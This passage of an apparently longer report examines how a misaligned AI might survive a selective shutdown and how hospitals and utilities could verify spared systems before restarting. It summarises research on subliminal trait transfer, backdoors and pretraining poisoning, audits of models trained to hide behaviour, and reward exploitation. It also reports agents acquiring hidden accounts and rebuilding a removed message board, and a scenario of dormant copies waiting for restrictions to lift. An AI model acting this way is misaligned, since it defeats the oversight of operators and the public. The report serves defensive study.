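Many narrow systems also have fixed inputs and outputs. The scan reader receives an image and returns "suspicious" or "not suspicious", one bit of information. At 500 scans a day, its answers total about 60 bytes daily, so sending out a terabyte of weights through them would take more than 40 million years. The protection depends on how the hospital built the whole installation, because it disappears if the server that runs the scan reader also has an open internet connection.

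A stored copy does nothing until something runs it. Copies will remain after almost any shutdown, often kept on purpose, like the research model that OpenAI encrypted after the July break-in. The danger comes from copies that nobody knows about. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, so a developer that limits and records outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing the transfer. This monitoring helps only if it is in place before the emergency, and it doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

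A running copy of a frontier model needs enough chips, a job that the scheduler keeps restarting, and a connection to the systems it is meant to affect. If it loses any one of these, it can do little. The scan reader, the ventilators and the protection relays are therefore poor places for such a model to survive, which is the best argument for sparing them.

### What large exemptions leave room for

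In cloud services, by contrast, even a relatively small exemption could leave room for a misaligned model. Suppose a cloud region has 50,000 large AI chips and officials spare a tenth of them for hospitals, banks and utilities. If 99% of the spared chips are busy with legitimate work, 50 are idle. That is enough to run three copies of a model that needs 14 chips.

Smaller models also keep improving, partly through distillation, so a machine too small to run today's frontier model may be able to run an equally capable one in a few years. The argument that the hardware is too small will therefore weaken for ordinary servers and laptops long before it weakens for relays.

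The number of exemptions matters too. If each of 1,000 spared functions independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Nobody knows how likely a misaligned system is to survive inside a single spared function, and the probability surely differs between a cloud account and a ventilator. But a risk that seems negligible for one hospital may be unacceptable across a country. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices and return when authorities relax containment.

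A misaligned AI's influence on the spared functions before shutdown could persist without a copy of the AI, so the arguments about chips and memory don't apply to it. Computer security has two well-known cases of trusted software that carried out someone's hidden instructions. People wrote the code in both cases, so they are evidence about what trusted automation can conceal, but little evidence about what an AI would do.

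### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the first case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It concerns compilers, the programs that turn the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. A compiler is itself written as source code, and programmers normally use the previous version to translate each new one.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserted a secret password whenever the compiler translated the program that checks passwords. The other inserted both additions whenever it translated a new version of the compiler. After building the compiler once with these additions, Thompson could delete them from its source code, because the compiled version would put them back every time. A programmer could then read every line of source for both programs and find nothing wrong.

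The hospital faces a similar problem if its login supplier used a coding agent to maintain the service's build tools, the software that turns source code into finished products. Removing the agent and reviewing the source code would not be enough if one of the tools were already compromised. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves, a standard no modern hospital or bank could meet.

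Thompson's example also has limits. The hidden code had to recognize two particular programs, and a thorough rewrite of either could have stopped it from working. Although the source code didn't show the extra instructions, a skilled examiner could find them in the finished program. The compiler could do only what Thompson had chosen in advance, and the same is true of code left by a stopped model, unless that code can call another model to decide what to do next.

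### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, showed that hidden code can do physical damage from inside narrow automation. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed a role. The worm spread through ordinary Windows computers and searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers, which matched the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran.

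When Stuxnet found its target controllers, it changed how they ran the plant's centrifuges, for example by altering their speed, while replaying earlier, normal readings on the operators' screens. It also changed the software engineers used to inspect the controllers, so they would see the original program. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, according to outside estimates, although ordinary breakdowns may explain some of the replacements.

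Narrow automation, such as an industrial controller, is a poor host for a frontier model because it has fixed outputs and very little memory, but small malicious code can still do harm there. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, roughly two million times smaller than a terabyte of weights. The controllers it infected could only run centrifuges, but it damaged the centrifuges by making them run badly. Likewise, a changed pressure limit could cause a ventilator to kill a patient without any AI on the device, and the nurse's screen might show nothing unusual if the display depended on the same software.

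Stuxnet is weaker evidence that a misaligned system could do this across many spared functions. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and the worm did no physical damage on most of the computers it infected. To affect a hundred hospitals, a system would have to understand a hundred different installations or find one supplier that serves them all.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

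Code has an author who chose what it does. A trait can pass from one model to another without anybody choosing it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the training data seems to have nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

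1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers without telling it about owls.

The student often acquires the preference. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the share of student answers that named the owl as a favorite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. In another test, the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Students trained only on its numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

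Cloud and colleagues explain the effect through shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If the student takes one small training step on the teacher's outputs and changes by δ, then under certain conditions

δ · Δ ≥ 0,

so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves toward it, whatever the outputs are about. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because the same change then has a different meaning. Their experiments fitted this account, since the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

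Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that uses less computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found no transfer when training changed all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, the student model named the cat 3% of the time after full training and 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA version. But larger datasets also increased transfer, so Feng and colleagues think full training needs far more data to show the same effect, and a commercial developer would usually have far more.

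Nief and colleagues also trained a student model, under a standing instruction that it was ChatGPT, on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when given the same instruction, and in 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that the transfer is fragile, and it does make accidental transfer less likely to matter. But a hospital could test its letter-writing model under one instruction, find nothing, and then use it under another that brings out the hidden trait.

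### From favorite animals to unsafe behavior

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether traits more complex than a harmless fondness for owls can pass in the same way. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teachers' training set, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none with men's names. A behavior that depends on a trigger is called a *backdoor*, and it worries safety researchers because the model seems normal in any test that omits the trigger.

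In the same study, a teacher cheated in a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. However, most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens, which contain much more information than text. With text alone, the French backdoor appeared only after about 3.4 million training examples. Companies that distill their own models often have these probabilities, but outsiders who copy published answers usually don't.

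In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) report the experiment closest to the case of a hospital agent. They trained a teacher agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account, over reversible ones. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, and a filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

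Part of that gap arose because students had learned to act without looking around first, which is separate from the trait. Students whose teacher had learned only reversible actions in the same format still chose destruction 6.9% of the time. In a simulation that carried out each action and let agents investigate, 33.9% of the affected students' runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the comparison students and 6.4% for the original model. Results in the first test ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

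Two findings suggest the danger is smaller. The students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction, with one exception at 14.1%. Dang and colleagues tried and failed to pass on to students a habit that appeared only after a trigger phrase. They caution that their teacher had learned the habit weakly, which may explain why Dubiński and colleagues succeeded with a different habit.

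*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment, while an aligned teacher could realign a misaligned student. If that holds outside the laboratory, developers could repair some spared models without rebuilding them from scratch.

### How much depends on a shared base model

The need for a shared starting point matters for a selective shutdown because it limits which spared models could have inherited a trait through unrelated data. Most results support this requirement. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, then trained a Nemotron model on its answers to other questions. The Nemotron student scored 9.5% on letter counting, practically the same as the 9.3% scored by a student trained by an ordinary Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three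 animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to the rule. They ran thousands of tests with small models and counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every comparison student. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Chance alone would rarely have produced even a third as many successes. Transfer between unrelated models therefore does occur, but it is usually weak when the data consists of numbers.

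The transfer was stronger when the student wrote the text itself and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the effect seems to depend on the probabilities for animal names, since removing those names from training sharply reduced it in related tests. Some of it may therefore be ordinary teaching, with the obvious words still in the training signal. Dang and colleagues also saw a destructive habit pass from Llama to Qwen, but only on average. The rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, though one of the three students was less destructive than the original.

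The hospital's scan reader is safe from this route if its maker trained it from scratch on X-rays with doctors' diagnoses. The letter-writing model is more exposed, especially if it shares a base with the stopped model and its developer trained it on that model's outputs, as a company might do to make a cheaper version of its flagship. A model with a different base could still learn bad habits by imitation. If the frontier model's letters routinely discouraged patients from seeking care, a model trained to write similar letters would probably do the same, even without any subliminal effect.

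### Behavior planted in training text

A misaligned model could also influence its successors on purpose, by writing text that developers later train on. Nobody has shown a model doing this on its own initiative, but researchers have measured how much text it might take. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed a few harmful documents into the training data, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

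About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to influence. In these experiments, the number needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

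Writing gibberish is a simple behavior that would do little to help a misaligned system survive. Souly and colleagues also planted a switch from English to German in another model, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Both facts made it doubtful that a planted behavior would last in a finished product that can take actions.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that next step in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a rule that an agent should run an outsider's command when a trigger appeared, then turned the models into agents through three further stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the training text affected, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 600 million. The command almost never appeared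 on ordinary prompts without the trigger, and the affected models did as well as clean ones on standard ability tests.

The 32 attempts make the result look stronger than a single try would. If q is the average chance of success per attempt, a prompt-level rate of 92.7% implies only that

q ≥ 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 8%.

An agent that meets the trigger once would probably behave normally if q is near this minimum, but one that meets it every day would probably run the command within a few weeks. With a rarer, artificial trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

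The doses are also hard to compare. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 0.1% of the text was 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes at 0.0005%, or about 300 such documents, which is close to the earlier figure of 250. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to plant an action occasionally, but planting it reliably may take many more. Neither study tested models as large as frontier models.

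Timing limits what this route could achieve in an emergency. A scan reader or language model that finished training before the stopped model existed can't contain anything from it, but becomes vulnerable when its developer updates it with newer text. A behavior planted in public documents could therefore appear months after the shutdown, in a model that was clean when officials decided to spare it.

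### The most plausible route

No misaligned AI is publicly known to have survived a shutdown in any of these ways. The July agents came closest when they rebuilt their message board after OpenAI removed it, but OpenAI had not stopped the agents themselves.

Current systems would most plausibly survive through code and settings they put in place before a shutdown. Agents already routinely write software, change configurations and hold credentials, and Colgan and colleagues report that some have acquired accounts their operators did not know about. An agent could leave such an account behind through carelessness, without planning to survive. The Stuxnet and compiler cases show that code can keep working inside trusted systems after its author has left, though experts wrote that code with a clear purpose.

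Several laboratories have produced models that inherited traits from other models' outputs. Companies routinely train models on such outputs, so accidental transfer is likely to happen somewhere. A dangerous trait is much less likely to pass intact. The new model usually shows the trait less often than the model it learned from, and a preference for destructive actions is still far from a plan to evade human control.

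For a frontier model whose developer guards the weights well, a hidden stored copy is less plausible than a leftover script, and a hidden running copy is the least plausible because it also needs large chips and continuous power. Either copy would be far more dangerous than the script. The order of plausibility changes for a capable small model with public weights, since anyone can already store or run a copy.

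The routes can also combine. A forgotten account may be harmless by itself, and a file of weights on a backup disk does nothing on its own, but together they could give a program, or a person who wants to restore the model, both the weights and the permission to run them.

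## How could the spared systems be checked, and when could the rest restart?

After the shutdown, the hospital's staff know that the frontier model has stopped, but not whether it left an account, a script or a changed setting in the systems that are still running. They can't examine everything at once, so they have to decide which systems they can already trust and in what order to check the others, because a compromised system can invalidate every check that relies on it.

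### Four grounds for trust

| Ground | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system is older than the suspect model | The model had no part in building it | Later updates, changed settings and ordinary faults |
| People know its source code and training data | They can look for harmful code, or for data that came from the suspect model | Whether the running program matches the source, and what a model learned from the data |
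| Its design limits what it can do | The worst it can do by itself | Harm within the limits, and changes to the limits |
| It has passed tests | It behaved well in the tested situations | Every other situation, including a hidden trigger |

Age is the best of these checks against a misaligned model, and it is easy to establish if the records exist. Ventilator software that the manufacturer last changed in 2019 can't contain code from a model trained in 2026. Any later update weakens the argument, and so does any doubt that the copy is authentic. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that an "old" program downloaded from the internet may be a doctored version, and prefers original media that someone has protected.

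These grounds are stronger together. The scan reader's fixed outputs limit the harm it can do, but its answers could still be wrong. If it was also trained before the suspect model existed, that model is unlikely to have influenced it.

### Inventory, credentials and clean copies

Staff first list every program, scheduled job, account and outgoing connection, match each one to a person or service that needs it, and disable the rest. A compromised computer may leave items off its own list, so staff should also read its disk from a different machine. This inventory could take weeks at a large hospital, and it can still miss things that no central record covers, such as a contractor's laptop or a modem installed for remote repairs.

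They then replace all the credentials, working from a clean machine because a compromised one could record the new passwords as people type them. The login service needs checking before anything that depends on it, since whoever controls it can issue new credentials. Changing people's passwords is mostly inconvenient, but passwords built into equipment are harder to replace because some devices then stop working until a technician visits.

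Comparing software with known good copies is faster, because a computer can check the hashes of thousands of files in minutes. The copies must date from before the suspect model had access and have been kept out of its reach since. Perez proposes that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. The main drawback is that old copies lack recent security fixes, so restoring them may remove the model's changes but leave the system vulnerable to ordinary hackers.

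### Rebuilding software from source

A build is reproducible if compiling the same source code always produces exactly the same program. If several organizations each compile the source and all get the file that the hospital is running, nobody altered the program between the source and the hospital. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, says the aim is to let third parties agree on whether a build was compromised.

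Much free software now meets this standard. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) examined more than 709,000 builds from Nix, a large collection of free software, and reports that between 69% and 91% matched bit for bit, depending on the year. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has gone further by blocking non-reproducible packages from the branch that becomes its next release, according to *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* (Borisov, 2026).

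A mismatch is weak evidence of tampering because most have innocent causes. Even if 91% of packages matched, a hospital with 2,000 packages would have about 180 mismatches to explain. *Nix* (2026) reports that build dates written into the file explain 14.8% of mismatches, and that the four causes the researchers looked for together explain only 19.7%. Investigators would have to work through the rest by hand.

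Matching builds can also mislead. If all the organizations use a compromised compiler of the kind Thompson described, they will all produce the same compromised program.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler answers Thompson with a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code S and the second compiler T. The method, which he calls diverse double-compiling, has three steps:

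1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. This shows that the process is repeatable, but a malicious compiler would pass.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. The file for B will look different from A, because T translates in its own way, but B should do the same job.
3. Compile S with B and compare the result with A, bit for bit.

If S is the source of A, then A and B are two translations of the same program. Given the same input, they must produce the same output, so the file from the third step must equal A. The second and third steps don't use compiler A, so it cannot influence them. If the files differ, either A contains something that isn't in its source, or one of the method's assumptions is false, for example because the compiler uses random numbers.

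T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't react to S in the same way as the code hidden in A. An old compiler is a good choice, because its makers could hardly have planted a reaction to a program that did not yet exist. In an AI emergency, a compiler on a read-only disc made before the suspect model existed would be close to ideal. Wheeler demonstrated the method on a small C compiler, using the compiler gcc as T.

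A successful comparison shows only that the program matches its source. If a coding agent put a back door in the source, both will contain it. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and deletes it from the next. The compiled program keeps the code, but a reviewer who reads only the latest source won't find it. Reviewers therefore have to read every change since the suspect agent first had access, or repeat the test on every release.

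The work is difficult, but only a few people have to do it. Wheeler suggests that a trusted organization run the test on isolated machines and publish the hashes of the programs that pass. The hospital could then check its own copies in minutes, and software companies would not have to publish their source code.

Nothing similar works for a language model. People can't read its weights as they read source code, and two training runs on the same data usually end with slightly different weights, so retraining wouldn't give an exact file to compare it with. Its owner can instead train a replacement on data that predates the suspect model. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $1.2 million for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, and almost nothing for the scan reader.

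### Attestation and accounting

Hardware attestation can prove that a machine is running a particular file, which is useful once the other checks have approved that file. It depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key from a chip designed to prove its location could make the chip report a false location, and they doubt that current AI chips could resist a well-resourced state. A capable misaligned system might pose a similar threat.

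Accounting for all computing is meant to find any unlisted copy of a model. The cloud region in the previous section spared 5,000 large chips, which provide 120,000 chip-hours a day. A hidden copy on 14 chips would use 336 of those chip-hours, or 0.28%. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the chip-hours, or 99.98% if the model fits on a single chip, so small errors in the records would hide a copy of either size.

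Traffic is even harder to account for by volume, because a harmful command may be shorter than an email. Operators would do better to list the destinations each spared function needs and block the others. Interviews and whistleblower programs may also help, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. An engineer who saved a model on a backup disk for a test has little reason to hide it.

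### How well do audits find hidden behavior?

The hospital's letter-writing model is too complicated to verify like ordinary software, so its owner would have to audit it by questioning it or examining its internal activity. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such audits work. They trained 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

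The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which has another model write many varied scraps of text for the target to continue outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. These internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, which had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had been trained less strongly against confessing. One tool meant to push models toward honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

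Repeating an audit helps less than these averages suggest, because some behaviors are harder to find than others. If misses were random, five runs at 58% would find the behavior 99% of the time. In ordinary conversation, the investigator recognized a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from a separate auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare concern in 37. An owner with time for several audits should therefore use different tools.

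Suppose there is a 10% chance that a spared model has a hidden behavior, and an audit that finds such behaviors 58% of the time finds nothing. If the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

That is useful, but it would not justify giving the model control of anything dangerous. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably find more. But a capable misaligned model might hide its aims better than a model that researchers trained to keep one secret.

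A newer method did better on a smaller test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models it tried. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. This made the test clean but excluded any models that seldom show their behavior, and those are the ones an owner would most need help finding. Even setting that selection aside, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%.

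### A water utility

Suppose a town's water utility has 40 controllers that run pumps and add chlorine according to fixed rules, and a small model that forecasts the next day's demand. It also has a maintenance agent that ran on the frontier model officials have just stopped. The agent read pump data, wrote work orders and changed controller settings after an engineer approved them.

The utility first disconnects the controllers from its office network and runs them from their local panels. Two technicians then compare each controller's program and settings with offline copies. They use a laptop that has never been on the network, because malware can alter the software used for inspection, as Stuxnet did. At 15 minutes per controller, the job takes five hours. Meanwhile, a chemist tests the water by hand to check the chlorine level without relying on the screens.

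| Part | Main ground for trust | What the utility does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controllers | Fixed rules, older than the agent | Compares with offline copies | 5 hours |
| Chlorine controllers | The same, but a fault could poison people | Also swaps in spares bought before the agent arrived | 1 day |
| 300 passwords and keys used by machines | None until replaced | Replaces them at 15 minutes each, with five people | 2 days |
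| Forecasting model | Known data and limited output | Retrains it from the original meter readings | 3 days |
| Maintenance agent | None | Leaves it off | Until the model is cleared |

The spare controllers guard against changes to the internal software that runs beneath a controller's program. A controller altered in this way could send the technicians a clean copy of its program while running a different one. Replacing all 40 controllers would be safer, but few utilities keep that many spares.

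The forecasting model needs retraining because last spring the agent rewrote the script that prepares its data. The model may be fine, but retraining it with an older version of the script takes less work than proving that. Until the retrained model is ready, operators can fill the tanks according to last year's demand and add a margin.

The slowest job is reviewing what the agent did before it stopped. If it made 900 changes and each takes 20 minutes to review, three engineers need two and a half weeks. If 30 of those changes affected controllers or alarm limits, the engineers should review them first, which takes about half a day. They should also set aside the agent's saved notes before anyone connects a new model to them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which instructions someone else had planted stayed active across an agent's sessions, and the agent did not recognize where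 they came from.

### Checking with suspect tools

Those engineers may be used to reviewing changes with an AI assistant. They lose it if it runs on the stopped model, and they may not be able to trust it if it runs on a related one. The same doubt applies to audits, because the AuditBench investigator was itself a language model. Perez finds the problem in Anthropic's safety policy, which states that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might also be good at obscuring evidence, so such analysis should meet very high evidentiary standards. Perez considers this a poor response because such a system could obscure the evidence itself.

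People can still use a suspect tool's warnings to decide what to examine first, but they can't treat its reassurances as a reason to skip anything. If an assistant reports that line 212 of a script creates a hidden account, an engineer can look at that line. But if it reports that the script is clean, the engineer has learned very little.

Testing the assistant with planted faults would show whether it is competent, but would not expose an assistant that reports those faults and omits others. Wheeler's approach of checking with a second tool is better here. That tool should come from a different developer, predate the suspect model if possible, and run on an isolated machine, so that the two are unlikely to hide the same faults. An older model will find fewer faults, and the review will take longer.

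Staff who can't work without AI can't judge either tool's report. The utility therefore needs at least a few people who can read a controller's program unaided, and it has to find them before the emergency. Otherwise it will depend on the manufacturer's engineers, and every other town will be calling them too.

### Conditions for restarting

Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat "resets the clock" to the conditions before the shutdown. In his example, an AI system has hidden parts of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the authorities appear to be relaxing their restrictions. A quiet period would not show that the threat is gone, because the system would stay inactive until the restrictions seemed to ease.

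Even without a trick of this kind, a quiet period is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a restarted system behaves well for 30 days, we still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a fault that appears on nearly 10% of days.

Gruetzemacher therefore wants systems to return in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until someone has verified that the threat is gone. In safe mode, the maintenance agent could read copies of the pump data and write suggestions that are not carried out. Testers could also falsely tell it that the emergency is over and watch for a change in its behavior. A separate proposal from Perez, a compulsory delay before irreversible actions take effect, would suit the next stage. The agent could then order parts or change a setting, but a person would have a few hours to cancel.

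A reasonable set of conditions for restarting would be:

1. Investigators know what went wrong and have repaired it, or the developer has gone back to a version from before the fault.
2. Staff have replaced the credentials and checked everything the system can reach.
3. The system has passed through safe mode, including a simulated end to the emergency.
4. Someone who doesn't profit from the restart has certified the first three.
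5. Operators reconnect one site at a time and can stop each one again within minutes.

Perez notes that Anthropic went back to an earlier version of Mythos Preview during training in February 2026, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it was scored. Going back works only if the developer can tell when the fault began. If nobody can find the cause, the first condition can't be met and the system should stay off. For an emergency that has spread through whole networks, Gruetzemacher thinks replacing the hardware would give almost complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage approached an existential catastrophe.

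None of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey specifies who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would not change that, because its orders have no time limit and no conditions for resumption. Fable 5 returned in stages after Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but no statute required this.

Perez would have every emergency order state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met. He would also make each order expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. This conflicts with Gruetzemacher's view that each restriction on an adversarial system should stay in place until verification is complete. Expiry protects people from officials who stop a harmless system and forget about it, but it could also let a dangerous one restart because an investigation ran late. One compromise would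 let restrictions on spared or suspected systems expire but keep the system that caused the emergency off until its developer meets the conditions.

### The pressure to restart early

Each day of checking has a price. If a further check costs D in lost service and reduces the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cost L, the check is worthwhile when

Δp × L > D.

Suppose the water utility loses $5,000 a day without its maintenance agent, and a compromised agent could cause $50 million of harm. Another week of checking costs $35,000, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than 0.07 percentage points. But if the utility would pay for only a tenth of the damage and its customers would bear the rest, the week is worthwhile for the utility only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.7 points, so the utility would restart too early even if it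 calculated perfectly.

The same incentive is stronger for an AI developer, because customers may leave for a competitor while it checks its model. The developer also knows the most about whether that model is safe. Perez regards this combination as the central difficulty in deciding when to stop a system, and the difficulty applies equally to restarting one. The voluntary arrangements so far haven't removed it. When OpenAI resumed training in October, the outside evaluators had not verified the repairs it reported.

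The pressure to restart is also medical, because patients wait longer for scans and appointments while the hospital checks its systems. Gruetzemacher warns that the damage from broad restrictions grows the longer it takes to remove the threat. He also expects a hidden system to stay quiet, which would make it very tempting to restore service. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI shutdown, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water. A town whose water supply works without the maintenance agent can wait for the two and a half weeks of review to finish.
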